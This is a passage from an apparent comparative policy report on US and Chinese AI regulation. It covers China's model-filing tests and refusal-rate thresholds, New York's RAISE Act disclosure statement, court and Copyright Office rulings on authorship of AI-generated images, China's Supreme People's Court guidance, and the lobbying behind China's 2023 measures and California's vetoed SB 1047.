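| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
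| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of such content |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
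| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can give up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. That last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses all political questions. The questions a general-purpose model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

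The 90% pass mark for answers is in the main body of the standard. The sample sizes, refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference", which leaves local officials some room to vary them.

The whole document may not be strictly applied. CSET's introduction to the translation says it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Pi and colleagues are unsure whether officials have the capacity to verify such detailed submissions. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped write the tests they have to pass.

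The standard also covers models that run on a phone or laptop instead of in a data center. These models need a built-in module that checks their output against a keyword list, keeps safety logs, and updates the list when the device goes online. The same filing system covers American companies. In July, a notice from Beijing's cyberspace office, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), listed Apple Intelligence among seven on-device services that had completed filing. By November, Apple's filing had expanded to include tablets and laptops, according to a headline from the business news outlet Yicai, which also carried *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

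### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and local offices had registered 955 apps built on filed models, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for ten months earlier. The latest batch of 133 filings includes one service for human-like interaction, which the companion chatbot measures have governed since July.

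The older algorithm registry is larger. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations by November 2025, and nearly nine in ten concerned generative AI. About three quarters of the organizations had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had only two. The first appeared in a June 2024 batch, seven months before the model that made the company famous, so someone reading that batch closely could have noticed the company early.

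The CAC's notice counts the services that completed filing but not the companies that failed the tests or gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Local governments treat a high count as good news. In January the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) announced that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

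### New York's disclosure statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the closest equivalent to a Chinese filing. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Most of the act concerns safety plans and incident reports, but one section requires registration.

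The enacted section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a developer as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Few companies can meet both conditions. Developers file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

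The statement must give the developer's names and addresses, three people whom officials can contact, and its owners. A privately held developer lists everyone who has held 5% or more at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. Developers also pay a share of the office's costs.

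The section doesn't require developers to submit anything about the model itself, such as its training data, test results or a description of what it does. It also has no approval step. A developer meets the duty by filing and paying, and the office publishes its name on a list. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the smallest revenue the act covers.

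In China, a generative AI service that fails the tests doesn't launch, whereas nobody tests models under New York's section. The wording of the two laws is misleading on this point. New York's section resembles a license because it bans developers from operating until they have filed, while China's Article 24 resembles a notice because it lets companies file after they have started.

New York's duty is broader than China's in one respect, because it applies to developing a model as well as releasing it. A company therefore needs a statement on file even for a model it does not release, whereas China's filing covers services offered to the public.

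### Federal inventories and other American filings

The federal government also keeps AI registers, but of its own systems. Executive Order 13960, signed by President Trump in December 2020, required civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Congress made inventories a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which covers current and planned uses, and the White House budget office kept the requirement in its April 2025 guidance. Agencies publish the lists, apart from sensitive entries. The military and the intelligence agencies are largely exempt.

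A company that sells software to an agency may see its product in one of these lists, but it files nothing. The agency describes what the tool is for and whether it has a large effect on people's rights or safety. No outside body has to approve an entry before the agency uses the tool.

State filing duties already in force are narrow. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. California and a few other states also keep registers of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, but an AI company appears on them only if it sells such data.

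The table compares the Chinese filings with the New York statement and the federal inventories.

| | China: algorithm filing | China: generative AI filing | New York: RAISE Act statement | US: federal inventories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Federal agencies, about their own AI |
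| Before or after launch | Up to ten working days after, but often before in practice | Before | Before developing or operating a model, from 2027 | Yearly, for current and planned uses |
| What the filer discloses | Design, data sources, safeguards, self-assessment | The same, plus keyword lists, test questions and labeling rules | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Purpose and likely impact of each use |
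| Who can read it | Officials, with a short public summary | Officials, with a short public summary | Officials, with a public list of developers | Anyone, apart from sensitive entries |
| Whether the state can refuse | For missing paperwork | Yes, in practice | No approval step | No outside approval |

The American and Chinese entries differ on nearly every line. If convergence is measured by what a filing allows the state to do, there is little of it to explain in this area.

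### Registers with different purposes

Pi and colleagues explain why two registers can have little in common beyond their name. They compared China's system with the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that government bodies use, because both are compulsory and fairly mature but come from very different political systems. They read 26 official documents, including the Chinese self-assessment templates, and analyzed the published entries in both registers. They compared the registers' aims, legal basis, scope, the information required, and how each government publishes and updates that information.

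The British register is nearly the reverse of the Chinese one. Departments describe their own tools, nobody checks the descriptions, and a department can still use a tool it failed to register. But the public can read almost everything, in a searchable database with fields for a tool's data, its risks and who is responsible for it. The register had roughly 80 records by 2025.

Public registers are of limited use without enforcement. In 2022, two English police forces registered a tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. In the entry, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before using the tool. By 2025 nobody had updated the entry, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

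Pi and colleagues conclude that a register's function depends on its design. China's is mainly for gatekeeping and supervision, and Britain's is for public accountability. China's public entries contain little detail, but together they show which companies are active and how fast the industry is growing. The study covers how the registers work on paper, and Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how Chinese officials check a submission. They also didn't compare either system with an American one, but the US federal inventories clearly belong with the British register, because both record the government's own use of AI for the public to read.

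China's registry may have drawn on New York City's directory, as Sheehan suggests, but the two systems differ because they serve different purposes.

### A general tool or a license?

One view is that any regulator would want a registry, whatever its politics. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and several American cities have registers of some kind, Canada announced its first federal one in November 2025, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. A regulator has to know that a company exists before it can question it, and New York's three contacts meet that need.

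Registries are also easy to extend without creating a new system each time. China started with recommendation algorithms, then added deep synthesis and generative AI, and in 2025 worked its labeling requirements into the same procedure. On this view, China and New York are at different stages of a similar process, and New York's office could add requirements as it learns.

The reply to the general-tool view is that China's system works as a license rather than a list. A provider that expects the test will filter its training data and block thousands of keywords before it applies, so the system can shape every model on the market while refusing very few. Defenders of the general-tool view can point out that 497 more generative AI services got through in the first ten months of 2026 and that some cities pay companies to apply, but the number of successful filings doesn't reflect what companies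 did to succeed.

The reply is right about generative AI but weaker for the older algorithm registry. There, officials mostly check that the paperwork is complete, and a general wish to know what companies are running explains the system fairly well.

The case for convergence is still weak when we look at changes over time. In 2022 no American state required AI developers to register. New York will from 2027, so the two countries have moved slightly closer in the type of rule they use. But over the same years China went from collecting descriptions of algorithms to testing models before release, which took it further from anything in American law. The details of New York's statement show no sign of Chinese influence either. Ownership thresholds and a charge for the regulator's costs are common in financial supervision, and the Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers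 for their oversight. These details are better explained by existing American law than by copying from China.

New York could still narrow the gap, because the section lets the new office decide what other information the statement must contain. The office could ask for test results or a description of each model, but nothing in the section would let it reject a developer because of bad results.

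## Who owns what AI produces

Neither Congress nor China's legislature has passed a law on who owns a picture made with AI, so American officials and Chinese judges have had to apply copyright laws older than the technology. Copyright is therefore a good test of whether similar old laws lead to similar AI rules.

US and Chinese copyright law start from the same principles. Only people and organizations can be authors, and copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Both countries also require a patent's inventor to be human, and China's patent guidelines have stated this expressly since 1 January 2026, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

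The disagreement is over whether someone who uses an image generator, revising a typed description until a picture is good enough, is the author of that picture. In late 2023 a Beijing court treated such a user as the author, and the US Copyright Office did not.

### A machine cannot be an author

An American author generally has to apply to the US Copyright Office before suing someone for copying, so the Office usually decides first what counts as authorship, and judges then review its decision.

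In the first important case, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his software, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal judge in Washington upheld the refusal in August 2023, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed in 2025.

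The appeals judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make sense only if the author is human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

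The case did not affect most users of AI. Because Thaler had named the software as the author, the judges did not have to decide what happens when a person claims to be the author. The Supreme Court also sets no precedent when it refuses to hear a case.

The Office itself addressed what human users can own, in guidance of March 2023 and a report of January 2025. Its position, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, is that a person can own what they contributed to a work that includes AI material, but prompts alone don't make them the author of the output. The Office has granted thousands of registrations for works created with AI. One, for the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, covers the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced.

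### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen won an art prize at a state fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and applied to register it that September. The application did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news, and the Office asked how he had made the picture.

Allen replied that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, getting four images each time. He used a feature that produces variations on a chosen image, and eventually accepted one. He then enlarged it, fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program. The Office considered the Photoshop work creative and was willing to register it if Allen disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath. He refused, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024.

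In January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office argued in a court brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that prompts are ideas. Under American case law, someone who tells an artist what to make is not the author of the result. One court denied authorship to a woman who had described to programmers what her company's software should do, and another denied it to a home builder who had given a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. But a person who directs the work in such detail that the other party only transcribes it can be an author. A court allowed such a claim by a man who had supervised a printer's preparation of a map.

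The dispute therefore depends on whether Midjourney transcribes prompts or interprets them. The Office cited Midjourney's user guide to argue that it interprets them. According to the guide, a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. In one example in the record, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four different bunnies, several with their ears up and at least one that looked unhappy. In another, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers. If one prompt can produce a dozen different pictures, the person who wrote it did not decide what any of them would look like.

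On this view, the number of prompts does not help Allen. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work earns copyright. The Office treats his 624 attempts as a sign of how little control he had.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde even though a machine had produced the image, and courts have protected photographs that depended heavily on luck. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his motion, in which he argues that nobody could call his picture "garden variety" after it won a competition. The Office replies that it never questioned whether the picture was original, only who had supplied the originality. The photographer in the 1884 case had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen would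 not reveal his prompts, saying this might be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office could not check whether he had made comparable choices.

The Office has the stronger argument about the 2022 version of Midjourney. Nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. But the Office's reasoning may not cover later tools. The brief accepts in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A user who keeps a picture and changes only the sleeve of a dress has a stronger claim to have decided how the sleeve looks.

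The case appears to be undecided. Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, and a law professor, Edward Lee, filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The coverage listed in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* ends with the Office's filing in January 2026. Even a ruling for the Office might not settle the question. The judge has to defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact, though not to its reading of the statute, so the Office could win because its account of how Midjourney works is reasonable. For now the American rule on prompts is an agency's rule, and the courts have upheld only the human-author requirement it is based on.

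### Chinese courts protect two pictures

Chinese courts addressed the question directly and were at first more generous. In 2019 and 2020, courts in Shenzhen and Beijing held that copyright could protect text that people had written with the help of AI. The first ruling on a picture, *Li v. Liu*, came on 27 November 2023 (Chen Yuwen, 2024, *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*).

Li had used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make a close-up of a young woman at dusk in the style of a photograph. Li chose a model, wrote prompts for what the picture should include and what it should leave out, set the parameters, and posted the result on Rednote. Liu cut off Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an online article.

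According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary, the court watched the software at work and found that changing single prompts or parameters produced different pictures. It held that Li had made an intellectual investment from conceiving the picture to selecting the final version, and that the choice and arrangement of elements and the adjustments along the way reflected Li's taste and judgment. The AI model could not be the author, because Chinese law recognizes only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organizations as authors. The court ruled that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologize and pay compensation. Neither side appealed.

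A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, announced a similar decision on 7 March 2025. The plaintiff, Lin, had used Midjourney and then Photoshop to make a picture of half a heart standing on water in front of a city, with its reflection completing the shape. Lin registered the copyright in China, which the US Copyright Office would not have allowed for the whole picture. An inflatables company and a property developer posted similar images and built a real half-heart at one of the developer's sites.

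The court read Midjourney's user agreement, which gives users the rights in most of their output, and looked at how users can revise prompts and details. It found that Lin's prompts and later changes were original choices. The defendants had to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and the inflatables company also had to apologize. But Lin's copyright covered only the flat picture. The physical half-heart built on water used an idea found in many earlier works. The court left that idea free for anyone to use.

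### Stricter rulings in 2025

Twelve days after the Changshu announcement, another Jiangsu court, in Zhangjiagang, rejected a claim. The plaintiff had used Midjourney to create three pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies, with a jelly-like texture. She posted them on Rednote with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. Talks with one group of companies failed, and the companies then entered prompts based on hers into Midjourney, modified the results over several rounds, and manufactured the chairs. She asked for 200,000 yuan and the destruction of their stock.

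The court accepted that copyright protects AI-assisted work if a person supplied original input and used the AI as a tool. It required records of the creative process that showed distinctive choices and changes to the first output. The plaintiff had no adequate records. When she tried almost the same prompts again, Midjourney produced noticeably different chairs, and she acknowledged that its output was random. Her appeal failed. The Copyright Office also relies on this unpredictability in its case against Allen.

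In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, announced that a similar ruling of its own had survived an appeal. China IP Law Update describes the case in *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Zhou claimed to have made a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" during a business partnership with a company that later used it in promotions. The company replied that both sides had worked on the prompts. Zhou had kept no records from the original session and recreated the picture with the same software during the lawsuit. The court held that this simulation did not prove how the original was made. A claimant has to explain, with evidence, their thinking, their prompts and how they selected and modified the picture.

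The third case, from Shanghai's Huangpu district in November 2025, concerned the prompts themselves. According to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*, a company had entered phrases such as "by Alphonse Maria Mucha" and "Papyrus" into an image generator in 2022. When two people published nearly identical pictures, it sued them for 9,000 yuan, alleging that they had copied its prompts. The court found that the prompts described style and material too simply and conventionally to show any personal artistic judgment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, describe the holding as treating unstructured, list-like prompts as mere ideas. This is close to the Office's language, but the court decided only that nobody owned those phrases. A user whose prompt is unprotected can still argue that the picture they chose from the results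 reflects their creativity.

Lawyers disagree about how much changed in 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues see a shift from accepting basic selection and direction to demanding verifiable creative control. Technology's Legal Edge attributes the different outcomes to different facts: the successful plaintiffs had revised their pictures repeatedly, while the Zhangjiagang plaintiff claimed the first output from a single round of prompts. Both readings have some merit, because the principle stayed the same but proof became harder. In 2023 the Beijing court accepted that the plaintiff, Li, had made the picture independently because nobody had shown otherwise. In 2025 it put the burden of explaining the process on Zhou. One of its judges, Wang Yanjie, said that the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it still applied, but that courts need to look at each case more closely because AI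 takes much less intellectual effort than painting.

A criminal case in 2026 showed that Chinese courts would still protect some AI-made work. *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (Redfearn, 2026) reports that a court in a Guangzhou district also called Huangpu convicted two people who had recorded more than 1,700 AI-made short dramas from their screens and resold them cheaply. They received fines and suspended sentences of eight months. The defense argued that the dramas were automated output that nobody owned. The court disagreed because the creators had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts.

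An American court might have reached a similar result. A human writer owns a script under American law too, and a pirate who copies a drama copies its script. The Guangzhou ruling is therefore better evidence that China is willing to punish copying than that the two countries' laws on prompts differ.

### Allen's picture in China, Li's in the United States

Under the reasoning of *Li v. Liu*, Allen would probably own the whole of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had an idea, revised his prompts hundreds of times, chose among the results and retouched the one he preferred, and the Beijing court found enough creative judgment in a shorter process.

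Allen's secrecy would be a serious problem under the 2025 rulings. A Chinese court would want to see his prompts, the images he rejected and his Photoshop changes, ideally in records from the time. He could probably win if he had kept these records and agreed to show them. Without them he would be in Zhou's position, and running the prompts again would not help. In the US, disclosing the prompts would not answer the Office's argument that any written description of a complex picture, however detailed, leaves major elements for Midjourney to fill in.

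Li would do worse in the United States than Allen has. The Office would probably classify Li's prompts as ideas, including the ones that listed what to leave out. Li could answer that Stable Diffusion, unlike Allen's version of Midjourney, lets a user fix the random starting point and reproduce a picture from the same settings. The Office could reply that repeating a picture is different from deciding what is in it. The Beijing court's summary mentions no editing by hand, so once the AI-made material was excluded from the claim, there might be nothing left to register. Liu could then have copied the picture without infringing copyright.

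The table applies the same tests to the half-heart and the butterfly chairs. Entries marked "actual" record what a court or the Office decided or offered, and the others are estimates.

| Picture | Reasoning of *Li v. Liu* (2023) | Chinese demand for records (2025) | US Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Whole picture | Whole picture, if he shows records | Photoshop changes only (actual offer) |
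| Li's portrait | Whole picture (actual) | Whole picture, if Li kept records | Probably nothing |
| Lin's half-heart | Whole picture | Probably the whole picture | Photoshop changes only |
| Butterfly chairs | Uncertain | Nothing (actual) | Nothing |

Neither country now protects a picture made with one round of short prompts, but they still differ on pictures that took long and careful prompting. Chinese courts consider how much a person contributed and can protect the whole picture if that was enough. The US Copyright Office protects only the parts a person made. A claimant's main risk in China is therefore missing evidence, while a claimant in the US can have complete records and still own very little of the picture.

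### The Supreme People's Court leaves the question open

China's highest court, the SPC, could have settled the country's position in 2026 but chose not to. In spring it was drafting rules to clarify legal boundaries for AI, including in copyright, according to MLex's *China fast-tracks AI judicial rules to clarify copyright, data boundaries*. On 20 April it published a plan for its work up to 2030 that covered the legal status of AI-generated content and the use of training data, according to the National Law Review.

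Then on 7 September it issued an opinion of 24 articles, its first guidance devoted to disputes over AI. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) confirms that the opinion leaves open whether copyright can protect AI output and whether training a model on copyrighted works is infringement. The lawyer Sarah Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the SPC acknowledged significant disagreement on both points during drafting and wanted more experience from actual cases.

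The opinion is a policy document, less formal than the judicial interpretations that lower courts must apply. It creates no new law, though Zhao thinks it will carry considerable weight in practice. It covers harms from deepfakes to self-driving car crashes, and its main contribution is a general rule on liability.

China's Civil Code allows three kinds of liability. Under ordinary fault, the injured person must prove that the defendant was to blame. Under presumed fault, the defendant must prove that it was not to blame. Under no-fault liability, blame doesn't matter. The SPC made ordinary fault the default for harm involving AI unless a statute provides otherwise. To judge fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it carries, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it. The SPC explained that heavier liability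 could discourage innovation while the industry is young. Dang (2026) reports in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* that the court's president had made a similar point to the legislature earlier in the year, telling delegates that courts had respected the "margin for error" in new technology.

Lower courts had disagreed about this. Three disputes over copyrighted characters, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe, show the range:

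- In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI platform directly liable because its system had itself generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman. The platform had to pay 10,000 yuan.
- In December 2024 an appeal court in Hangzhou held a different platform liable only for contributing to infringement. The platform should have known that users were training add-on models on Ultraman and had done too little to stop them. It owed 30,000 yuan.
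- In November 2025 a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district held a user liable but not the platform, which had a complaints system and suitable contract terms.

Under the more lenient approach, courts look for active involvement or fault, according to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG reports that by January 2026 a Hangzhou court had also ruled out strict product liability by deciding that generative AI is a service, not a product. The SPC therefore endorsed a position that several courts had already reached.

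Two other provisions affect AI companies directly. If a provider receives proper notice that its service is generating content that violates someone's personal rights, such as the right to their likeness, it must promptly take the necessary measures or risk liability for the harm. Users who deliberately write prompts to produce such content may also be liable. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce evidence about where its training data came from, what records it kept of training and how the model works. Because only the developer normally has such evidence, this provision makes it easier for rights holders to find out whether a model was trained on their work. The SPC has not decided whether such training is illegal.

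The United States has no national counterpart to the opinion, because state courts apply their own liability rules case by case. As an American example, Zhao cites a California jury's finding in March 2026 that Meta was negligent in designing Instagram. Negligence is also a form of fault, so the two systems are similar on this point, but the similarity long predates AI.

### How far courts account for the change

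Courts explain only part of this. In the United States, an agency wrote the rule on prompts, and courts have confirmed the broader principle behind it. In China, courts made the rules, but those courts had little power to bind others. The SPC has adopted the Beijing Internet Court's rulings on cloned voices and virtual likenesses as models for other courts, but not *Li v. Liu*. Cases without this endorsement may have limited authority, according to the National Law Review.

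The Beijing Internet Court also lost its main means of developing the law when the SPC moved online copyright disputes to ordinary local courts from 1 November 2025. The change was meant to let the internet courts concentrate on newer kinds of case. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025) suggested that the SPC might regard the law on AI pictures as settled, but the opinion of September 2026 makes that unlikely. Judges in many places will now decide such cases without a national rule, and their rulings could move closer to the American position or further from it.

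The clearest citation between the two sides is in the US Copyright Office's report of January 2025, which describes the Beijing Internet Court's 2023 ruling in *Li v. Liu* in a section on international approaches. The Office did not follow that ruling on prompts. When its brief against Allen argues that prompts are ideas, it relies on American cases and Midjourney's user guide and mentions no Chinese ruling. The Beijing court's summary of *Li v. Liu* relies on China's Copyright Law and mentions no foreign law, but this is weaker evidence because a summary leaves out much of a judgment.

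American ideas could still have reached Chinese judges through scholarship. Chinese academics cite the Office's letter on *Zarya of the Dawn*, and some now make similar arguments. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) argue in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that a machine weakens the causal link between a person's creative act and the result, and that elaborate prompts do not necessarily make the output original. They add that copyright law need only let the AI industry operate normally, without giving it extra incentives.

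The Office published its report two months before the Zhangjiagang ruling, so the court could have copied its position. But if the court had done so, it would have ruled that prompts alone can never be enough. It instead required records and named the refining of prompts as one way to show originality. None of the Chinese cases includes the Office's main procedural demand, that applicants disclaim the parts AI made.

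The explanation based on old law fits better. Courts and an agency acted before any legislature, they used the vocabulary of their own statutes, and China's stricter approach came from its ordinary rule on who must prove a claim. Shared technology helps explain why the results became more alike in 2025. The Zhangjiagang court and the Copyright Office were judging the same product, and in both places its randomness counted against the person claiming authorship.

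Both countries have left the question of training data to the courts. *人工智能生成内容著作权规制的全球趋向与本土路径*, an article comparing national approaches, finds that countries leading in AI tend to rely on case law and let the copyright and AI industries argue it out, while countries trying to catch up are more likely to legislate in favor of AI developers. It recommends that China borrow from the second group and relax its conditions for using copyrighted works in training. The SPC's decision to wait for more cases is closer to the first group's approach.

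## Industry pressure on lawmakers and regulators

Courts in both countries are still deciding whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work. On most other questions, companies have lobbied lawmakers and regulators, usually for lighter regulation. Wu's explanation for the similarity between American and Chinese AI rules depends on this influence. Lobbying explains a particular rule only if companies changed the rule and the change brought it closer to the other country's. Companies have often changed rules, but those changes have much less often made the two countries' rules more alike.

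### China's generative AI measures, April to July 2023

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took comments until 10 May. The CAC and six other departments adopted the final text on 10 July. Nearly every substantive change loosened the rules.

| Clause | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same, but exempts companies, universities and others that don't offer the technology to the public |
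| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to make data more so |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
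| Assessment and filing | Every service offered to the public | Only services that can influence public opinion |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies, and suspension or termination of the service | No fines of its own; warnings, public criticism, orders to correct and suspension |

The change on training data mattered most. Models learn from billions of web pages, and nobody can guarantee that all of them are true, so a strict reading of the April draft would have made every large model unlawful. The exemption in the scope clause also mattered, because it lets a bank give its own staff a chatbot without coming under the measures. Dropping the fines made less difference, because a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) is trivial for a large platform, and officials can still impose much larger ones under China's data laws.

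It is harder to say who got the text changed, because the CAC did not publish the comments it received. Companies had an obvious interest, and Sheehan counts their policy staff among the people who do most to shape Chinese AI rules. Chinese legal scholars also criticized the accuracy requirement as unworkable. But the list of signatories suggests that some of the pressure came from inside the government. The CAC issued the draft alone, while the final text was also signed by the state planning agency and the science and industry ministries, whose job is to make the industry grow. The final text also has new clauses on shared computing power and public training data, which are usual concerns of those bodies. They may have been passing on what companies told them or pursuing their own targets, and the text would look much the same in either case.

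Companies gained less on political content. The final text dropped duties that would have stopped them from building models at all, but it kept the requirement to uphold "socialist core values" and the filing duty, which officials now run much like a license.

### Rules as a signal to investors

Zhang explains China's leniency without relying much on lobbying. She borrows law's "expressive power" from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that a law can change behavior by giving people information and helping them coordinate, even if nobody enforces it. In her reading, the 2023 measures signaled to companies and investors that the state wanted AI to grow, and to ministries, local governments and data holders that they should help. She finds that the measures gave the public little protection.

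Zhang's account of the Chinese government's motives is persuasive. The state makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its interests. The economy slumped in 2023, and American limits on chip exports made officials more reluctant to burden Chinese developers. AI's harms, such as job losses and discrimination, had not yet threatened political stability. Zhang warns that the resulting leniency could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage while making accidents more likely.

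Zhang also says that law helped American technology companies grow, citing the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who argues that low liability and weak privacy rules made Silicon Valley possible. Governments in both countries have used light regulation to support an industry, so China's leniency in 2023 did not necessarily come from America or from companies' requests. Her argument fits rules that protect the public better than rules that control speech, where she describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement.

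The fate of China's planned AI law fits her argument. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but the 2025 plan did not. There is still no official draft, though groups of Chinese scholars have published their own. A government that wants to reassure investors has good reason to prefer agency rules, which it can soften in three months, to a statute with fixed duties. But disagreement between ministries over who would enforce the law could also have caused the delay, and there is little public evidence that companies asked for a delay.

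### The veto of SB 1047

Industry requests are easier to trace in the United States. SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have been the first American law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack.

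OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several of California's members of Congress. The legislature dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred, then passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The industry was divided over the bill. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size, so it could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous and burden large ones doing harmless work. He did not say that it was too expensive for companies, but he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies,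 so he clearly had their interests in mind.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It still required developers to publish a safety plan, but dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability, audits and holding back dangerous models. So opponents of the first bill delayed regulation by a year and made it lighter.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hold back dangerous models. China also puts conditions on the release of generative AI, although its tests are mostly about content and SB 1047 was about mass casualties. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead, so on this point the successful opposition to SB 1047 kept American and Chinese rules from becoming more alike.

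### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state law on AI, never took effect in its original form. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful bias by AI systems that help make important decisions such as hiring and lending.

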